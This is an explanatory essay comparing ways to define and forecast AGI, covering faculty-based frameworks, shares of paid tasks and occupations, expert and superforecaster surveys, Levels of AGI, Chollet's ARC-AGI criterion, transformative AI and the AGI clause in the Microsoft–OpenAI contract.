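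Burnell and colleagues' framework covers ten faculties, but they don't name a level, such as the human median, that a system must reach in each to count as AGI. They write that a system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample in every faculty, but they would still want further scrutiny, since no sample captures everything people can do. They state more firmly that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

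One standard takes the median over people rather than subfields, and makes that the level to look for in every faculty. Suppose a system outperforms 90% of people in six faculties and 20% of people in the other four. It would pass a median over faculties, because it is above the median person in more than half of them, but it would fail the stricter standard because it is below the median person in four. A system that outperforms 51% of people in each faculty would pass both, although it has no outstanding ability.

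Percentiles can exaggerate small differences when most people perform about equally well. If nearly everyone recognises 99 out of 100 everyday objects, a system that recognises 97 would be near the bottom of the human range, even though the difference might never matter in practice. In mental arithmetic, where people differ widely, the system could make many more mistakes and still outperform most people. A low percentile can therefore mean a serious gap or a trivial one, so it helps to look at the raw scores as well.

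How a framework treats tools can also change a system's profile. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't reveal how the parts fit together and users get the whole system. But when a system looks up a historical date, it demonstrates internet search rather than memory of history. They suggest deciding test by test whether to allow tools, and giving the people in the comparison the same tools as the system. Hendrycks and colleagues are less willing to count search as a substitute for memory, so the same system could have a serious weakness in one framework and none in the other.

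Burnell and colleagues' published profiles are hypothetical, partly because good tests are scarce. Google DeepMind launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. A median over faculties would have been hard to calculate then, since half of the faculties lacked adequate tests.

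### Should a list for machines come from people?

Both frameworks take their domains from research on people, and machines' abilities may not divide up the same way. Burnell and colleagues agree that some parts of human cognition may not matter for AI. They note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world through laser measurements of distance or taking in text without seeing or hearing it. They call their list a starting point and expect to revise it. They judge a system by what it can accomplish rather than how, so a machine doesn't need a humanlike memory as long as it keeps track of information well enough.

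That answer works if AGI means having the breadth of human ability, because the list then has to cover only what people can do. It works less well for measuring how capable AI is overall, because a system could gain powerful new abilities without any change in its profile.

A second objection is that a test can measure an ability in people without measuring the same ability in a machine. Psychologists can learn about a person from how many digits that person can repeat, because human working memory is limited and people use it for many other tasks. A computer program can store a million digits and be unable to do anything with them. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing many narrow abilities separately and by advising testers to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised the answers. They treat passing any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions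 help against memorised answers, but they don't establish that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. That would require checking whether machines that do well on the test also do well at work that depends on the ability.

Whoever writes the list could also choose domains that suit a favoured system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with taking its list from an existing theory, since nobody can drop a domain after seeing the results without openly revising the list. But it treats later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and certify a result as a separate matter. Those decisions were made for AI and leave room for the same kind of bias. The paper also points out that the definition leaves open whether a system may wait to be prompted, which could matter a great deal for a system that can do everything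 asked of it but never starts anything itself.

Finally, separate scores may overlook how abilities work together. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that complex tasks rarely use only one domain. Following a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and working memory. Some of their tests therefore combine abilities, and Burnell and colleagues add their two composite faculties for the same reason. *GIM* uses only tasks that draw on several abilities, but it still has to file each task under one main category. Nearly every model looked unusually good at following constraints, possibly because the harder tasks with constraints were in other categories.

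Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have much to learn about how each faculty relates to performance outside the laboratory. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people, but they acknowledge that no one has yet shown this. If researchers measured how much a weakness in each faculty reduced the quality of real work, they could estimate the weights, and how far strength in one faculty makes up for weakness in another, instead of choosing them.

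## Criteria based on tasks, occupations and effects

A criterion for AGI can be based on paid work instead of subfields or mental faculties. Employers already divide this work into tasks and jobs and judge whether it is done well enough, so a forecaster has less to define. But someone still has to decide how much of the work AI must be able to do. Researchers have asked AI specialists about several thresholds, and the answers give a rough estimate of the years between them.

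### Shares of paid tasks

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay. Respondents said when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do a given share of these tasks at least as well as a typical person. For the larger shares, they answered once for many AI systems taken together and once for a single broadly capable system. Counting from 2018, the median answers give these dates:

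| Share of paid tasks | Kind of AI | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many systems | 2023 | 2028 | 2047 |
| 90% | Many systems | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 90% | One broad system | 2033 | 2051 | 2078 |
| 99% | Many systems | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| 99% | One broad system | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

These answers are the closest thing to direct evidence of how long AI would take to get from the middle of a list to its end, because the same people answered about every share. By their answers, AI takes 15 years to go from half of the tasks to 90%, and another 25 to reach 99%. The share that AI can't do therefore halves about every seven years. At that pace, AI would reach 99.9% around 2093 and would never reach 100%.

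Requiring a single system to do the tasks adds about eight years to the forecast for 90% of tasks and none to the forecast for 99%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't ask when one system could do half the tasks, because they didn't think a broadly capable system would be able to do only half. If they were right, a single system that met a median criterion would soon go far beyond it, and the exact threshold would matter little. But today's general-purpose models look rather like the system they ruled out, because one model can attempt a wide range of office tasks but can't do most physical ones.

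The dates themselves deserve little weight. In a separate question, the median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. Individual answers covered the entire possible range, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the answers have minimal value for quantitative forecasting. Fifteen people gave at least one answer that amounted to "never".

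People from the conference on human-level AI expected every threshold to be reached sooner than people from the two more general conferences did, and the gap was larger for the higher thresholds. After adjustment for occupation, region and gender, the first group's expected wait was about 31% shorter for half of the tasks and 54% shorter for one system that could do 99% of them (assuming that the regression uses natural logarithms).

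Researchers can also ask workers about their own jobs, which they know better than the economy as a whole. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's employees think AI could handle at least four fifths of their present work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives overall figures of 75% for Anthropic staff and 28% for US workers.

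If the threshold is one half, AI would match Anthropic's staff by 2030 but not US workers in general. Both groups could be right, since AI is much better suited to programming than to nursing or roofing. Anthropic's staff also know the technology well, but they work for a company that sells it.

Mertens and colleagues measured success at tasks instead of asking for opinions. They project that, if recent trends continue, the best language models will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. That is much earlier than the 2043 date for 90% of all paid tasks, but they left out physical work and required only minimally sufficient quality. A 90% success rate on each task also isn't the same as doing 90% of tasks reliably, and one failure in ten would be too many for some employers, such as airlines.

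### From tasks to whole occupations

AI could do half of a lawyer's tasks without being able to replace any lawyers. Suppose that every occupation consists of 20 tasks, and that the tasks AI can't do are scattered among occupations at random. If AI can do a share $s$ of all tasks, the share of occupations it can do completely is

$$s^{20}.$$

When AI can do half of all tasks, it can fully perform about one occupation in a million. At 90% of tasks it can perform 12% of occupations, and at 99% it can perform 82%. In practice, AI could perform more occupations than the formula implies, because the tasks it can't do would cluster in certain jobs. A job with one awkward physical task, for example, usually has several. Even so, AI will usually reach a given percentage of occupations later than the same percentage of tasks.

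The share of tasks that AI can do is therefore more useful for forecasting how jobs will change, while the share of occupations it can do is more useful for forecasting how many jobs could disappear. Neither is enough to predict unemployment, which also depends on prices, laws and what customers will accept.

### Every task and every occupation

When the threshold is 100%, the difference between tasks and occupations should disappear. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can also do every occupation (FAOL), so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But in all three rounds of the AI Impacts survey that Grace and colleagues report, the combined forecasts put FAOL much later than HLMI. The table shows when the forecasts reach a 50% chance of each.

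| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from a fourth round, which Katja Grace mentions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 1,580 researchers answered the survey in December 2024 and that the results came out in September 2026. The survey team thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The gap has narrowed since 2022 but is still longer than most people's careers.

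Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers. They assigned the two questions to people at random, so differences between the respondents probably don't explain it. The questions differed in two ways besides the definitions. Only people answering about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before answering about FAOL, people gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for one of their own choosing that was likely to be among the last that machines could take over.

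The second difference seems more important. People who have just tried to imagine the last human job will be thinking of work that is slow to automate when asked about all jobs, whereas people asked about "every task" may think of work in general and answer for something closer to a typical task. If so, the gap between HLMI and FAOL partly measures the time between automating typical work and automating the final holdouts, even though both questions are about the latter.

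Sarma and colleagues offer another explanation, that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. This contradicts the survey, whose definitions both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction, but that would be a misreading of the question rather than a difference between the criteria.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking one question. He pools the answers with equal weight and takes the median forecast, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He worries that people who can see both dates choose whichever suits them. Of seven articles he found citing either result, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date.

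Pooling makes it harder to pick a convenient date, but it also hides an unresolved contradiction. If respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not the forecast for either one. Adamczewski's analysis of the FAOL answers shows how misleading a single date can be. Many respondents thought full automation by 2080 or 2100 was almost impossible, and many others thought it was almost certain, so the combined date of 2116 falls between these two groups' forecasts. Under the survey team's original method, the chance of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843, compared with 2110 for HLMI.

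The 2023 survey also allows a comparison with the median-subfield criterion. AI Impacts' web page on the survey gives no date extrapolated from progress in respondents' own areas, but the journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper does. Its median projection is 19 years to human level, or 2042, compared with 36 years from 2020 in the earlier calculation. The median area would therefore reach human level five years before AI can do every task, if the HLMI answers are right, or 74 years before it can do every occupation, if the FAOL answers are. The survey can't show whether requiring human-level performance in everything, rather than in half of AI's subfields, is a minor detail or the most important part of the forecast.

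### A professional's non-physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, avoids "every task" by setting several thresholds at once. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a worker at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
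2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is stricter about occupations than about tasks. A system could qualify without being able to do one particular accounting task, but not if it couldn't do accounting at all.

The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The experts' middle 50% range runs from 2039 to 2065. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance is later. Since they put the overall chance at 80%, it is the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is in the late 2050s if that probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

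The panel expects AGI later than the researchers surveyed in 2024 expected HLMI, even though HLMI also covers physical work and leaves out no tasks. This may be because the institute's definition compares AI with unusually good workers, and because the panel has to recognise AGI as well as see it built. The two groups of forecasters are also different. Subtracting one survey's date from another's therefore doesn't show how many years a stricter threshold adds, and comparisons within one survey are safer.

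The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. That is 20 years before the conditional date for AGI. The 2030 forecast may even be too late. The experts expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had already measured 3.1 hours in May, before the panel had finished answering.

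### By the time the last occupation falls

Muehlhauser argues that AI will probably be far better than people in many occupations before it matches them in the last one. This is also an objection to near-universal thresholds, because AI would reach them only after the interesting change was over. Muehlhauser suggests that AI may seem to "woosh" past such a milestone.

The dates from 2018 show how large this effect could be. If AI can do half of paid tasks in 2028 and 99% in 2068, then by 2068 it will have been at human level in half of them for at least 40 years. Computers went from beating the world chess champion to being far better than any human player in much less time. Research, negotiation and planning probably leave as much room for improvement, but some tasks don't. For example, a machine that reads every label correctly can't get better at it.

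The objection is strongest for people worried about losing control of AI. A system far better than people at AI research and computer security could be dangerous decades before any machine can rewire a house. Muehlhauser notes that fast change could still follow the milestone if the abilities that matter most for improving AI were the last to reach human level.

The last occupation to be automated is what matters to someone who wants to know when people will no longer be needed for any work. AI's superhuman performance in other occupations makes HLMI and FAOL poor warnings, but not wrong criteria for that purpose.

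### Levels instead of a line

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least as well as the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at least as well as the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a translation system is compared with translators.

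"Levels of AGI" rates breadth separately from performance. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 the paper placed ChatGPT at the first level of general AI, and classed the programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go as narrow systems at much higher levels.

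To reach a given general level, a system must perform at or above that level on most tasks. The median-subfield criterion sets the required share at one half, but "most" leaves it unspecified. Suppose a system scores at these percentiles of skilled adults on ten tasks: 99, 97, 96, 95, 93, 91, 60, 55, 30 and 5. If "most" means six of the ten, the system is an Expert, because its sixth-best result is 91. If it means eight, the system is only Competent, and if it means nine, it is below Competent.

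Levels are useful in policy because different risks can begin at different levels, and a regulator can set safeguards for each level. They also let forecasters give a date for each level instead of a single date for AGI. But regulators can't tell from a system's level which tasks it fails at, and two Expert systems could need quite different safeguards.

### Tasks that are easy for people

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, suggested in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. His criterion needs no list of domains or weights. Superhuman abilities wouldn't make up for a single ordinary task that AI couldn't do, so the criterion resembles the all-domains rule, except that it covers every easy task anyone might invent.

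ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is an attempt to find such tasks. The player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI model at the time of the test's release scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for that model. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

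The standard harness is the right one for comparing models because it gives each the same help. But Chollet's criterion is whether a task is hard for AI, and users can run a model with whatever software works best. The higher score is therefore more relevant to his criterion, provided that the features would help with unfamiliar tasks in general. If they mainly suit games of this kind, the model still has a weakness that they hide.

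Even the higher score wouldn't satisfy the criterion, because someone might still invent other tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Researchers have already replaced two versions of ARC-AGI as models improved. Tidying a stranger's kitchen is easy for most people and still hard for robots, so AI clearly fails the criterion if physical tasks count. If they don't, learning a job over several months would be a good next test.

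The criterion gives researchers a practical way to look for gaps in AI's abilities, but it is harder to use for dating the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Nobody can prove that there are no tasks left that ordinary people find easy and AI can't do, so someone would have to decide how long an unsuccessful search must last. AI could also meet the criterion and still be unable to do the work of a surgeon or an engineer, since that work isn't easy for ordinary people.

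### Effects on society and on AI research

Many people care about AGI because of its potential effects on the world, and a criterion can be based on those effects. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues define it as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work, and note that researchers haven't agreed on a threshold.

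A threshold of one half is easier to justify here than in the median-subfield criterion. A society that no longer needs people for half of its work has changed greatly, whether machines have taken over the offices or the farms and factories. But a mind that lacks half of the human abilities, whichever half it is, may be missing something essential that its other abilities can't replace.

AI could also have effects on this scale without being AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that the impact would reach level 9 or 10. Their median answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other combines two medians, but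 the panel doesn't seem to think AI must meet the institute's definition of AGI to have effects this large.

The effects of a technology are difficult to date. Decades passed between the first electric power stations and the redesign of factories around electric motors, and economists could measure the full gain only afterwards. Adoption also depends on regulation and investment, so the same AI could be transformative in one country and not in another. A criterion based on effects helps to judge how much AI matters, but it may be met only long after governments needed to act.

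Milestones in AI research are meant to come early enough to be useful. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes several people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the "automated coder" as a milestone. This is an AI system that could do all of the coding at a company trying to build AGI, replacing its programming staff. The group forecasts when this will happen because automated coding could speed up later research. The milestone is much narrower than AGI, and a company can observe it more easily than a general change in society.

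This milestone would be a false alarm if choosing and running experiments limits research more than coding does. It could also come too late to serve as a warning, since AI that does 90% of the coding may already have changed how a company works.

A single discovery would be weaker evidence of general intelligence. Sacher and colleagues found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A system could do this with exceptional ability in one field, so the discovery would not show how many weaknesses the system still has.

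### Forecasts, policies and contracts

Muehlhauser recommends changing the definition to suit the question. To study the job market, one might forecast when machines will replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, after up to a year of training and at the same cost as a human worker. To study loss of control, one might require a machine to match a 90th-percentile worker in only the few most relevant occupations, after one month of training and at any cost. The second kind of machine could exist decades before the first. A government would want to know about it even if it cost a million dollars an hour and put nobody out of work.

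Most importantly, a forecasting question should mean the same thing to people who answer it at different times. A precise question about 90% of tasks does this better than one about "AGI", even if 90% is arbitrary. Forecasters who disagree can then look for the reason in their beliefs about AI. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that people with similar training who use the same definition still reach very different conclusions, so better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement.

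Policymakers need signs that plans should change more than they need a date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans that assume slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Support for displaced workers could depend instead on measured changes in employment. Tying both decisions to a single criterion would mean making them at the same time, although the research milestone might come years before any large change in employment.

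Contracts need criteria that both parties can verify. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and under OpenAI's original partnership with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI would have limited Microsoft's access to later technology. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are far easier to verify than general intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a narrow product, or build an AGI and sell it too cheaply to reach the target.

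In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel can consider evidence that no formula covers, but its members would still have to decide what "most economically valuable work" means. If the contract had used the median subfield of AI instead, they would first have had to agree on a list of subfields.
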